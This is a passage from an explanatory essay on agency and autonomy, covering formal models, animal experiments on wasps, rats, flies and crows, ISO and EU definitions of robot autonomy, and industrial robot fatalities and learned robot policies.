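The sugar around the bacterium is outside the boundary because the bacterium depends on the sugar but not the reverse. Bohr's stick is outside the person for a similar reason, since it remains a stick when the person puts it down.

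The criterion doesn't always give a single answer. Cells maintain themselves inside bodies, and bodies may maintain themselves within social groups. Barandiaran and colleagues expect several levels of agency to overlap in the same material. The bacteria in a person's gut depend on the person, who also depends on them to some extent, so an observer has to decide how much dependence is enough. Someone must also choose self-maintenance as the criterion. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or something people merely ascribe to them. For a bacterium it seems to be partly both, since the bacterium's organisation largely determines whether it meets the criterion an observer has chosen.

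This helps very little with the bin robot, which doesn't maintain itself and so provides no frame. An observer can still have good reasons to judge the robot apart from its training, but those reasons come from what the observer wants to know.

### An account based on internal mechanism

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (January 2026), Yoshiyuki Ohmura, Earnest Kota Carr and Yasuo Kuniyoshi try to formalize agency without relying on an observer. They object that an observer's judgment of a system may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals and determining one's own acts. They aim to find a mechanism for the fourth.

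They start from supervenience. A higher-level property supervenes on a lower-level state if the property can't change unless the state does. The average temperature of the air in a room, for example, can't change unless some of its molecules change speed. Let x be the lower-level state and X a higher-level property, with X = b(x). Suppose that the next value of x appears to depend on both:

next x = p(x, X)

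Replacing X with b(x) gives:

next x = p(x, b(x)) = p′(x)

The higher level no longer plays a role, because x alone determines what happens next. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the lower-level events without affecting them. If beliefs and desires only supervene on brain activity in this way, they cause nothing that the brain activity wouldn't cause anyway.

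To avoid this result, Ohmura and colleagues add a list of indices that specifies an equation between higher-level functions. The system measures how far it is from satisfying the equation, and feedback adjusts the lower-level state to reduce the error. A separate law changes the list, which changes the equation.

Suppose X multiplies a number by x and Y adds y to it, with x = 2 and y = 3. The first equation requires X and Y to give the same result in either order. Starting from 1, adding 3 and then doubling gives 8, while doubling and then adding 3 gives 5, so the error is 3. Feedback lowers x to 1, both orders give 4, and the system stops. Then the list changes, and the new equation requires applying X twice to give the same result as applying Y once. Starting from 1, X twice gives 1 and Y gives 4, so the system has to move again until x returns to 2.

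Nothing outside the system caused the second movement. For Ohmura and colleagues, the law that changes the equation is the "I" that starts an act. They prefer equations like these to a target such as 20 °C, because people set temperature scales by agreement and a system can't determine one for itself.

The paper proves only the lemma about epiphenomena, which follows from the substitution above. The rest is a design for a system that escapes the lemma, and it depends on several assumptions. The paper takes the boundary between the system and its environment as given, although *Defining Agency* requires an agent to draw it itself. It also assumes that the list has a law of its own, and it acknowledges that it isn't yet clear how a system would arrive at "meaningful" goals.

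The account also seems to depend on the observer. A physical machine has to store the list somewhere, perhaps in a few memory cells. If an observer includes those cells in the lower-level state, a single law covers the whole machine, and the separate law is only part of it. Ohmura and colleagues accept that such a system breaks no physical laws, so they would probably reply that the division into levels still explains how it works. But that division depends on which variables an observer counts as the lower level.

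The design also doesn't ensure that the goals are the system's own. A short program that switched between the two equations every minute would have a law of the required kind, even though a programmer had written that law.

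## What experiments on animals show

René Descartes argued that animals were machines. He compared them to the hydraulic statues in the gardens at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, which moved when water ran through hidden pipes. In his view, an animal could sense, move and form habits without thinking, because these abilities required only the right arrangement of bodily parts.

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes gave two tests for telling people from machines built to look like them, and held that animals fail both. The first is language. He thought a machine could be built to cry out when touched in a certain place, but not to arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. The second is flexible action. He thought a machine might do some things better than people, but would need a particular arrangement of parts for each kind of task, whereas reason can deal with any situation.

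The language test is a poor test of thought in animals, because an animal might work out where food is without being able to say so. A six-month-old baby would also fail it. The second test is more useful. Nobody can test an animal in every situation, but experimenters can change one thing at a time and see whether the animal adjusts what it does.

### Morgan's rule

An animal that copes with a change may still have done so without reasoning. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. His dog, Tony, had learned to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Trial and error was enough to explain this, so there was no need to assume that Tony understood latches. Morgan had seen him push his head between the railings in one place after another until he happened to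 lift the latch, and then get gradually quicker over the following weeks.

Bennett's objection to ascribing beliefs to thermostats rests on a similar preference for the simpler account. Morgan's rule can lead to mistakes, however, since an animal that reasons will often do what an animal acting from habit would do. Morgan later added that the rule doesn't forbid the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. To get such evidence, an experimenter needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

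### The digger wasp's forty inspections

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside. Then she comes out, pulls the cricket in and lays an egg, and the grub that hatches feeds on the cricket. In an experiment published in 1879, the French naturalist Henri Fabre waited until a wasp was inside and moved her cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times before giving up, and the wasp did the same thing every time.

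Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this experiment famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from *Sphex*, the wasp's Latin name, for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. But Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to Fabre's book and found that wasps of the same species in a second colony took the cricket straight in after a few rounds. A third colony behaved like the first. Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were exceptions but did not explain why.

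Later experimenters repeated the test on several species and also got mixed results:

| Experimenter | Wasp | Rounds before the wasp took the prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Still going after 40 in one colony; 2 or 3 for the first wasp in another |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | An American *Sphex* | 4, 4 and 7 on three different days, all with one wasp |
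| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Great golden digger wasp | 10 of 31 wasps did so during the test; 12 were still going after 15 |

Five of Brockmann's other nine wasps gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she tested fourteen wasps again, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

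Later accounts gradually left out the wasps that varied their routine. In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty rounds without mentioning his second colony, but added that the Peckhams' wasp had eventually pulled her prey straight in. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had turned to writing about the brain, listed their book among his references in 1963. His version left out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name, which made it hard to check. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, and many others followed them.

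Keijzer offers two explanations for the story's appeal. One is that people with opposite views can use it. Fabre, who rejected evolution, thought it showed how far instinct is from human reason, while Wooldridge used it to suggest that people are complicated machines too. The other is that a wasp may stop seeming like an agent once an experimenter can make her repeat herself at will. Similarly, in a 2003 study by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, moving objects that normally seemed alive stopped seeming so when the viewers controlled them.

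The inspection can also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so a wasp that skips it has to learn to turn at the entrance. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

A wasp that breaks out of the loop changes her method when it stops working, as counterfactual adaptation requires. But the Peckhams' wasp may not have learned much from experience, since she took four rounds on the first day, four on the next and seven on the last. Baerends suggested that an internal state, roughly a mood, makes a small set of movements available to the wasp, and that she can switch from one to another. That would make her rather like Ashby's homeostat, which stepped to its next setting when the current one failed.

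Baerends and his wife found better evidence of representation in the same species. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits each one without prey before deciding how much more to bring. They changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and showed that the wasp's later deliveries depended on what she had found during the inspection. The effect lasted into the next day. The wasp therefore carries a record of each nest that guides her hunting, and that record would be wrong if somebody emptied the nest after her visit. This is much closer to a belief than anything in a thermostat, even though the same wasp may repeat herself twenty times at the entrance.

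### Rats and food that made them ill

It is hard to find out what a wasp wants from her inspection. With rats, experimenters can choose the reward and later make it less desirable, a method called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type for free. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned and a control group averse to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), they did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so that the rats came to associate the food with illness.

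Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Withholding the food is essential to the test. If the lever had still delivered pellets, the rats that disliked them could have learned to stop pressing because each press had an unpleasant result. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and received something it disliked. The rats had learned separately that pressing brought pellets and that the pellets were disgusting, and they had to combine the two.

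The control rats had also been ill, which rules out the explanation that illness had made the rats less active. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) also concludes from this result that the rats must have pressed the lever partly because they knew that pressing it caused the pellets to arrive. If past rewards had only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, spoiling the pellets would not have weakened that link.

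Further experiments showed that the effect depends on where an action comes in a sequence. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to earn sugar water by performing two actions in a set order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the others did the reverse. Immediately after a single session with sugar, eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. During that session, both groups had performed each action 5.5 to 7 times a minute on average.

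The next day, neither action produced anything. The two groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. If the timing of the injection had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar, but half of them could taste it again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less often than the rest, but the extra taste made no difference to how often they performed the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat may have to taste the sugar again to discover that it no longer likes it, and that until then it will keep performing the first action as if it still wanted the sugar. The second action, which is closest to the reward, becomes less frequent without this discovery, apparently because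 of a simpler association between the reward and the cues around it.

This makes some devaluation results weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem, since an animal may perform an action less often through simple association. Robert Rescorla had found that rats pressed a lever less after a single illness even without tasting the food again, which seemed to be evidence against the need for discovery. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats, unlike those in their own earlier studies, didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food. Pressing the lever may therefore have been the action closest to the reward.

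The test also separates rats from some machines that learn from rewards. In the earlier example, a bin robot trained by Q-learning could come to value pushing a part away from the wall at 0.72, because a later grasp was likely to succeed. Suppose engineers now penalise every lift, and the robot receives the penalty only when grasping parts that are already in the open. Its estimate for those grasps drops below zero, but its estimate for pushing stays at 0.72 because Q-learning updates the value of a push only when the robot pushes again. The robot will therefore still push a part away from the wall, even though its estimate for the grasp that follows is now negative. It fails the test that the rats passed, although it counts as an agent under Butlin's definition.

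### When an action becomes a habit

Rats can also fail the test after enough practice. Adams reported in 1982 that when he spoiled their food, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed the lever less, but rats that had made 500 did not. By then pressing had become a habit that the lever alone could trigger. People do something similar when they drive to their old address a month after moving.

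Psychologists disagree about why habits form. Some think each reward strengthens a direct connection between a situation and a response. Others think an animal with a steady routine stops noticing any relation between how much it works and how much it receives. Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In a 2014 experiment, rats were still working for the food itself after sixteen sessions. But rats that have previously received amphetamine can form habits after very little training.

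Before the food was spoiled, an observer couldn't tell whether a rat was pressing the lever out of habit or to get the food, because it would walk to the lever and press it either way. Dretske's definition doesn't distinguish the two either, because the rat learned to press the lever in both cases.

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used such experiments to set a general standard. They argued that people should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experimental evidence shows that the action comes from a belief about what it will achieve and a desire for that result. Spoiling the food tests the desire, but to test the belief an experimenter has to change what the action achieves, much as Kenton and colleagues do with their mouse on the ice.

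Even running towards food can fail this second test. In an experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, a food cup moved in the same direction as a chick at twice the chick's speed, so it moved away when the chick approached and caught up when the chick walked away. A chick that understood this would have walked away from the food to get it, but the chicks mostly kept chasing it.

The chicks' persistence might have been rational, since approaching food had always worked before. In a later exchange with Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, Heyes and Dickinson considered a similar arrangement, in which an animal gets food only if it holds back from approaching. They argued that its persistence can't be rational, because getting food for staying away is what makes the animal approach again. Still, failing such a test is weaker evidence than passing it, because an animal acting on a belief may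 need many trials to give it up if long experience supports it.

### Fruit flies in an empty arena

Lever presses and nest inspections are responses to something in the animal's surroundings. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) asked what a fruit fly does when its surroundings never change. They glued each fly to a copper hook and hung it inside an evenly lit white cylinder 58 mm across. The fly could beat its wings but not turn. For 30 minutes, an instrument measured the twisting force the fly produced when it tried to turn.

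Thirteen flies saw only a white cylinder. Another thirteen could rotate a cylinder with a single black stripe by trying to turn, and thirteen more could do the same with an evenly dashed pattern. The flies in the white cylinder kept making sudden attempts to turn, although nothing had happened to prompt them.

The flies produced too many long gaps between turns to fit the simplest explanation, which is that random noise in the brain triggers turns at a constant average rate. At a constant rate, fewer than one gap in a hundred would be more than five times as long as the average. But a random process whose rate also varies randomly can produce many long gaps, so Maye and colleagues needed a further test.

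The researchers shuffled the gaps between each fly's turns. If each gap had been independent of the earlier ones, the order wouldn't have mattered. Shuffling made no significant difference for the simulated random process, but it did for the flies, which means that their earlier turns were related to later ones. More elaborate combinations of random processes came closer to the flies' record, but the long-range correlations they produced were still too weak.

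Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each record to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects needn't be proportional to their causes, did better than linear ones. The advantage was slight for the gaps between turns, but forecasts from the raw measurements were much more accurate overall. A later reanalysis using different measures, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, also found little randomness in the flies' behaviour without stimuli.

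Maye and colleagues conclude that a largely deterministic mechanism in the fly's brain starts the turns. The mechanism is so sensitive to its exact state that small differences soon lead to different behaviour, and nobody can predict the turns far ahead. The researchers call this genuine spontaneity.

However, the small program that halves and triples numbers is also deterministic and hard to predict, and it doesn't think. The figures on Wiener's music box also move without any stimulus, although their pattern never varies. The experiment is good evidence that a fly does more than react to its surroundings, but it isn't evidence that the fly has a reason to turn left rather than right.

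*Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) rejects free will as a metaphysical idea but proposes keeping the term as the name of a biological trait. Brembs, who also worked on the fly experiment, argues that even small brains combine internal and external processes to make flexible decisions. An animal that behaves unpredictably is harder for predators and competitors to outwit, and it may find resources that a predictable searcher would miss. It can still use responses that have worked before when events are reliable.

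These advantages explain why evolution might favour variable behaviour, but such behaviour has little to do with thought unless the animal puts it to use. Maye and colleagues suggest that an animal could vary its movements to find out which changes around it are effects of its own actions. A fly that tries to turn and sees the stripe move could learn that it controls the stripe. Ashby's chess machine would improve in a similar way.

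### Betty's hook

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty appeared to invent a tool for lifting a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, her mate had flown off with the hooked wire. Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket. The same study mentions that children given this kind of task usually fail up to the age of five, and most don't succeed until they are eight.

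At the time, biologists knew that these crows made hooked tools from forked twigs in the wild, but they had glimpsed how the crows did it in only four cases, and nobody had seen them bend anything. So Betty's hook looked like a new solution to a new problem, and it soon became a textbook example of animal intelligence. Closer observations of two wild birds, published in 2004, showed no bending either.

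Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016). They gave twigs to 18 wild-caught crows in field aviaries, and the birds made 85 hooked tools. Ten of the crows deliberately bent the shafts of some or all of their tools. Most held the twig underfoot and pulled or twisted the other end with the bill. One bird pushed its tool against a hard surface, and another wedged it into a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. The researchers later saw crows bend tools in the wild too.

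Rutz and colleagues explain that a crow has to bend a springy twig well past the shape it wants, because the twig partly straightens again. Garden wire stays bent, so the same forceful movement makes a sharp hook. Betty had lived in the wild when she was young, so she may have done to the wire what crows do to twigs. Morgan's rule is to prefer this kind of simpler explanation.

People had good reason to be surprised in 2002, but their surprise depended on having seen little of wild crows. *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, which describes the aviary experiment in more detail, also reports that 16 of the 18 birds pulled twigs loose in a way that nobody had conclusively recorded before. An observer has to know what an animal normally does before calling its action original. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans* includes this condition in its definition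 of innovative toolmaking, which must lie outside the animal's habitual repertoire.

Knowing the species' repertoire may not be enough either to tell whether a behaviour is new to an individual. Some New Caledonian crows cut tapered tools from *Pandanus* leaves. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of tool use, reports that captive adults with no experience of making these tools don't make them when given the leaves, even if they are already skilled with sticks. Young crows spend a lot of time watching their parents and take a year or more to reach an adult standard. Making a leaf tool could therefore be new for some crows but not others, and nobody recorded what Betty had learned before her capture.

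For this reason, Rutz and colleagues think rooks provide a more convincing case. Captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks, and nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to find food, despite a great deal of research. However, wild rooks might bend materials when they build their nests.

The new observations don't rule out that Betty understood what the task required, since an animal can have a reason for a familiar action. In later trials with aluminium strips, she bent straight ones and partly straightened ones that were too curved. Rutz and colleagues suggest that the original experiment should have included a task that didn't require a bent wire. If Betty had bent the wire there too, she would probably have been following a routine, but leaving it straight would have been evidence that she was fitting the tool to the task, regardless of how often other crows bend twigs.

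## Industrial robots that act in unanticipated ways

Biologists had to watch wild crows to find out what Betty might already have known how to do, but engineers can read the programs of most industrial robots. Robots still do things that the people near them don't expect, and when somebody dies, this can make it seem that the machine acted on its own. Engineers also call many of these machines autonomous, by which they mean something much narrower than independent thought.

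### What engineers mean by autonomy

*Robotics* (2021), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". It defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism that has a degree of autonomy and travels, handles things or positions them. Its definition of an industrial robot requires an automatically controlled manipulator that people can reprogram for different jobs and that has at least three programmable axes, but doesn't mention autonomy.

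This definition of autonomy counts only "intended" tasks, so a robot that abandons its job to do something nobody wanted is less autonomous under it. In everyday speech, people might say the same robot was thinking for itself.

The definition is also easy to meet. A thermostat has autonomy under it, even though it isn't a robot, because it uses its sensor and the position of its switch to hold a room's temperature without human help. The taught-path arm also has some autonomy, because it uses measurements to correct its joints. In a note, ISO suggests judging the degree of autonomy by the quality of a machine's decisions and its independence from people.

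A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps the same definition of autonomy. It distinguishes automatic mode, in which a robot carries out programmed tasks, from autonomous mode, in which it accomplishes an assigned mission without direct human intervention. Its example of autonomous mode is a service robot waiting for a command, which is far from the popular idea of a machine that thinks for itself.

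The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and instead classifies particular applications as collaborative or not. An arm that is safe to work beside when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife, even with the same program and degree of autonomy.

### Autonomy in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly as machines designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say this means some independence from human involvement. The requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program meets it even if someone types every input, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. The small program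 that halves and triples numbers would be autonomous, because a person types 27 and the program works out 111.

Whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on another requirement, that it infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission relates this mainly to how people build the system, for example by having it learn from data. One of its examples of AI is a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to grasp objects. The system doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use, so a bin robot with fixed weights counts.

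Systems that follow only fixed rules written by people don't count. The guidelines mention neither thermostats nor taught-path robots, but both seem to be excluded, since people built in the thermostat's rule and recorded the robot's positions.

Other cases are harder to reconcile. The European Commission excludes a chess program because it applies predefined rules and learns nothing from data. The program uses minimax, a method that looks ahead by assuming each player will make their best move, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. But the Commission includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists, and it lists search among the techniques of AI. It also excludes some systems that do learn, such as those that speed up established calculations. One sign that a system belongs in this group is many years of established use.

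A technique could therefore move out of the definition as people get used to it. The objection to Turing's use of surprise also applies here, because familiarity describes people, not the machine. The objection matters less in law, where the aim is to decide which products need special rules. The guidelines aren't binding in any case, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

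The guidelines bear more directly on thought when they distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are internal to the system, and people may have to deduce them from its behaviour. The purpose is the use the provider intends for the system. A bin robot's objective might be to make as many successful lifts as possible, while its purpose is to keep a packing line supplied. If it lifted and dropped the same part all day, it would meet the objective without serving the purpose. But an objective in this sense may be just a reward that engineers wrote down, so having one doesn't require the robot to represent anything.

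*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which will replace the EU's current machinery directive on 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to check any safety system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An example might be a camera system that learns to recognise hands and stops a press when it detects one. The stated reasons for the extra check include these systems' dependence on data, their opacity and their autonomy. The requirement doesn't cover software that can't learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions.

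The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a robot with fixed weights, whose behaviour came from machine learning but which no longer learns. Either way, the check would apply only if the network performed a safety function, so it would not apply to a policy that only picks parts out of a bin.

The European Union also requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee, at the time of sale, from intended changes in a machine's behaviour over time. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. A message such as "stopping because the gate is open" needs only a connection between a switch and a display, so a machine can show it without having reasons.

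These arrangements are still changing. According to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) instead describes the change as a postponement of the AI Act's obligations for machinery until 2 August 2028. On either account, the law covers who has to check a machine and what they have to check, and lawmakers can settle both without deciding whether the machine thinks.

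### Sifakis's five functions

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis proposed a more demanding definition. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, starts by comparing five machines that all work without a person at the controls:

| Machine | What it responds to | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room's temperature and the state of the heater | Switches on at one temperature and off at another |
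| Shuttle train | The position and speed of its cars, and the state of its equipment | Uses a fixed controller for safety, and calculates other commands on the way to suit the load and the passengers' comfort |
| Chess robot | Still images of the board | Chooses among strategies to suit the position |
| Football robot | Moving images of the players, the ball and the field | Plans in real time, combining attack and defence |
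| Self-driving car | Other vehicles, obstacles and traffic signals, through several kinds of sensor | Plans around a changing number of other road users, under rules that are hard to state exactly |

Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human help while adapting to changes in the surroundings. He divides it into five functions. Perception turns raw signals into relevant information, and reflection uses that information to build and update a model of the surroundings. Goal management chooses goals that suit the situation, and planning works out how to reach them. Self-adaptation changes how the system performs the other four functions, through learning and reasoning.

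An autonomous system must perform at least one of these five functions, and a fully autonomous system performs all five without people. The thermostat performs none of them, because it follows a fixed controller for a fixed goal and its signals need no interpretation. The thermostat by the roaring fire can't work out that its high reading doesn't mean the whole house is warm, but a system with perception in this sense might.

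Planning uses a model that divides events into those the machine controls and those it doesn't. A plan must reach the target, and no uncontrolled event during the plan may lead to a forbidden state. Suppose a driverless cart can carry a part to a packing bench by a short route past a door or a longer one behind a fence. The cart controls which route it takes, but not whether somebody steps out of the door. If the cart couldn't stop in time at some point on the short route, a safe plan avoids that route, even if people rarely use the door. But if the designers left the door out of the model, the same method will allow the short route.

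The taught-path robot performs none of the five functions for the part it picks up. Its operator looked at the part, chose the goal and worked out the movements. The learned-policy robot performs perception, because it turns a camera image into a reach towards a part. It is less clear whether it also plans, because a network can produce a push followed by a grasp without comparing that sequence with any other. In that case, any planning happened during training. If the network's weights are fixed, the robot lacks self-adaptation.

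Sifakis holds that autonomy depends on what a system does, not on the technique it uses. His chess robot can therefore be autonomous even if it uses minimax, which the Commission excludes from AI. He asks for more than working without supervision, and one of the functions he lists, reflection, requires a model that could be wrong. But a system needs only one of these functions to have some autonomy, so a car park barrier that reads number plates would presumably qualify through perception alone. The definition is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a single test.

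In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues separate the level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner may cross a room and avoid the furniture without any help. One that also schedules its cleaning around its owner has a greater scope of autonomy, but it may need help more often, so increasing the scope can reduce the level.

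Fisher and colleagues argue that certifying a machine sometimes requires knowing why it did something. A self-driving car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the best way to avoid a collision. The speedometer reading is the same in both cases, but an engineer would correct the stored limit in the first and examine how the car chose between risks in the second. The researchers see no benefit in describing a thermostat by beliefs and goals, because its behaviour is too simple. One can also ask whether such a description helps explain why a robot injured somebody.

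### How a fixed program can surprise an operator

A robot can move unexpectedly without having learned anything. ISO describes one cause, a singularity, which is an arrangement of the joints where the usual relation between their speeds and the hand's speed no longer holds. A nearly straight arm is a simple example.

Take a flat arm with two links, each of length L, and let θ be the angle by which the elbow is bent away from straight. If the hand moves directly away from the shoulder at speed v, the elbow has to straighten at this rate, in radians per second:

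elbow speed = v / (L × sin(θ/2))

Suppose each link is half a metre long and the program moves the hand outwards at a steady 10 cm per second. The elbow must turn at about 16° per second when it is bent by 90°, about 131° per second at 10°, and about 657° per second, or nearly two full turns, at 2°. When the arm is straight, no speed is high enough. Real controllers slow or stop the arm before then, but an operator who has watched the hand move slowly may still see the elbow suddenly turn fast.

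In the terms used earlier, the whip is unforeseen and may be unintended, but the program determines it completely. The instruction to move the hand at a steady speed and the geometry of the arm are each harmless alone, but together they become dangerous in a position the programmer didn't consider.

A stationary robot can also mislead people. ISO defines a protective stop as an interruption that keeps the program's logic so that the robot can restart. Suppose an arm has stopped because a part is jammed and a sensor reports that the part hasn't arrived. A technician who thinks the robot has finished or broken down frees the part, the sensor's signal changes and the arm resumes its next movement. An internal state does explain the movement, but that state is the controller's stored position in a program that a person wrote.

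### Three deaths

Robert Williams was 25 when he died at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, on 25 January 1979. The plant's automated system, made by a division of Litton Industries, stored castings on tall racks and fetched them with driverless vehicles. The system wasn't delivering parts properly, so Williams climbed into the racks to get some by hand. A vehicle came up behind him and its arm struck his head, killing him. His family sued Litton, arguing that the system lacked adequate safety devices, such as an audible warning. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

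The delivery problem may well have been a fault, but it explains only why Williams was in the racks. The vehicle that killed him seems to have been making an ordinary trip. The jury ruled on the company's responsibility for making the system safe, and could do so without supposing that the vehicle had departed from its program. In terms of Sifakis's planning method, the system behaved as if no person could be in that part of the racks.

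Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, on 4 July 1981. He was checking a robot that handled gears for a grinding machine. Opening the fence around the robot would have cut its power. Japanese labour officials said that December that Urada had apparently jumped over the fence, set the robot to manual control and then accidentally touched the start switch. The robot's arm pushed him against the grinding machine.

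On this account, the robot made the fatal movement because somebody accidentally started it, not because of a fault or an unforeseen interaction between correct rules. The safety system cut the power when the fence opened, which works only if everyone enters that way. It could not detect that a man was already inside.

The third case is different because the robot's movement itself was allegedly wrong. Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at the Ventra Ionia car parts factory in Ionia, Michigan. Her husband sued several companies in federal court in 2017. He alleged that a robot from a neighbouring section of the production line entered the section where she was working, tried to load a trailer hitch assembly into a fixture that already held one, and crushed her head between the two assemblies. He also alleged that the robot should never have entered that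 section or tried to load a full fixture, and that at least one safety system had failed.

A complaint gives only one side's account, so it doesn't establish the cause. Even if the robot moved as alleged, more than one explanation would fit. One is a fault, such as a broken door switch. But a similar accident could also happen with every part working as specified. Suppose that opening the door to a section stops only the robots that belong to it, and that a robot in the next section loads a fixture whenever a sensor reports that the fixture is empty. If a technician disturbs the sensor during a repair, it may report a full fixture as empty, and the neighbouring robot will reach in. The death would then result from the interaction of two rules that are each reasonable on their own.

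Under either explanation, the robot would have entered the section because of a signal or the lack of one. People could say it "believed" the fixture was empty, and McCarthy would probably have allowed this, since the description suggests checking the sensor. But the robot, like the thermostat, couldn't combine its belief with other information, such as the presence of a technician.

### Robot-related deaths in the United States

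For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched a government census of fatal work injuries for words connected with robots. He found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. Of those killed, 85 per cent were men, and the largest age group, with 29 per cent, was 35 to 44. Nearly half the deaths occurred in the Midwest.

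Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths (83 per cent). In 32 deaths (78 per cent), a robot operating under its own power struck the person, often during maintenance. Williams and Holbrook fit this general pattern, since both had gone to deal with a problem in an area where machines normally worked alone.

"Under its own power" means only that the robot's motors produced the movement, whether or not it was following its program. A keyword search can miss deaths if the record describes the machine in other words, and a count of deaths without a count of robots or hours worked can't establish how dangerous robots are. Layne's figures end in 2017, when nearly all industrial robots followed programs that people had written or taught, so they provide little evidence about robots with learned policies. They are good evidence about the circumstances in which people died, but they can't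 show how many of the movements were faults.

### A robot that recovers

When a robot runs a learned policy, engineers can no longer find out what it will do by reading a list of positions. In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (Science Robotics, 2025), Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu, Jeffrey Wu and Sergey Levine trained real robot arms on delicate jobs, including plugging in a USB stick, pressing a memory card into a computer's circuit board and fitting a flexible timing belt around pulleys.

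For each job, a person first guided the arm through a few successful attempts. The researchers also trained a separate network to recognise success from camera images, and used its output as the reward. The arm then practised by itself. When it got into difficulty, a person could take over, correct the movement and hand back control. The arm learned from the demonstrations, the corrections and its own attempts, and people needed to step in less and less as it improved.

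Luo and colleagues compared the result with a policy trained to imitate people, using a similar amount of human demonstration and correction. They tested each policy 100 times on each of these jobs:

| Job | Practice time | Success by imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB stick | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
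| Passing an object from one arm to another | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

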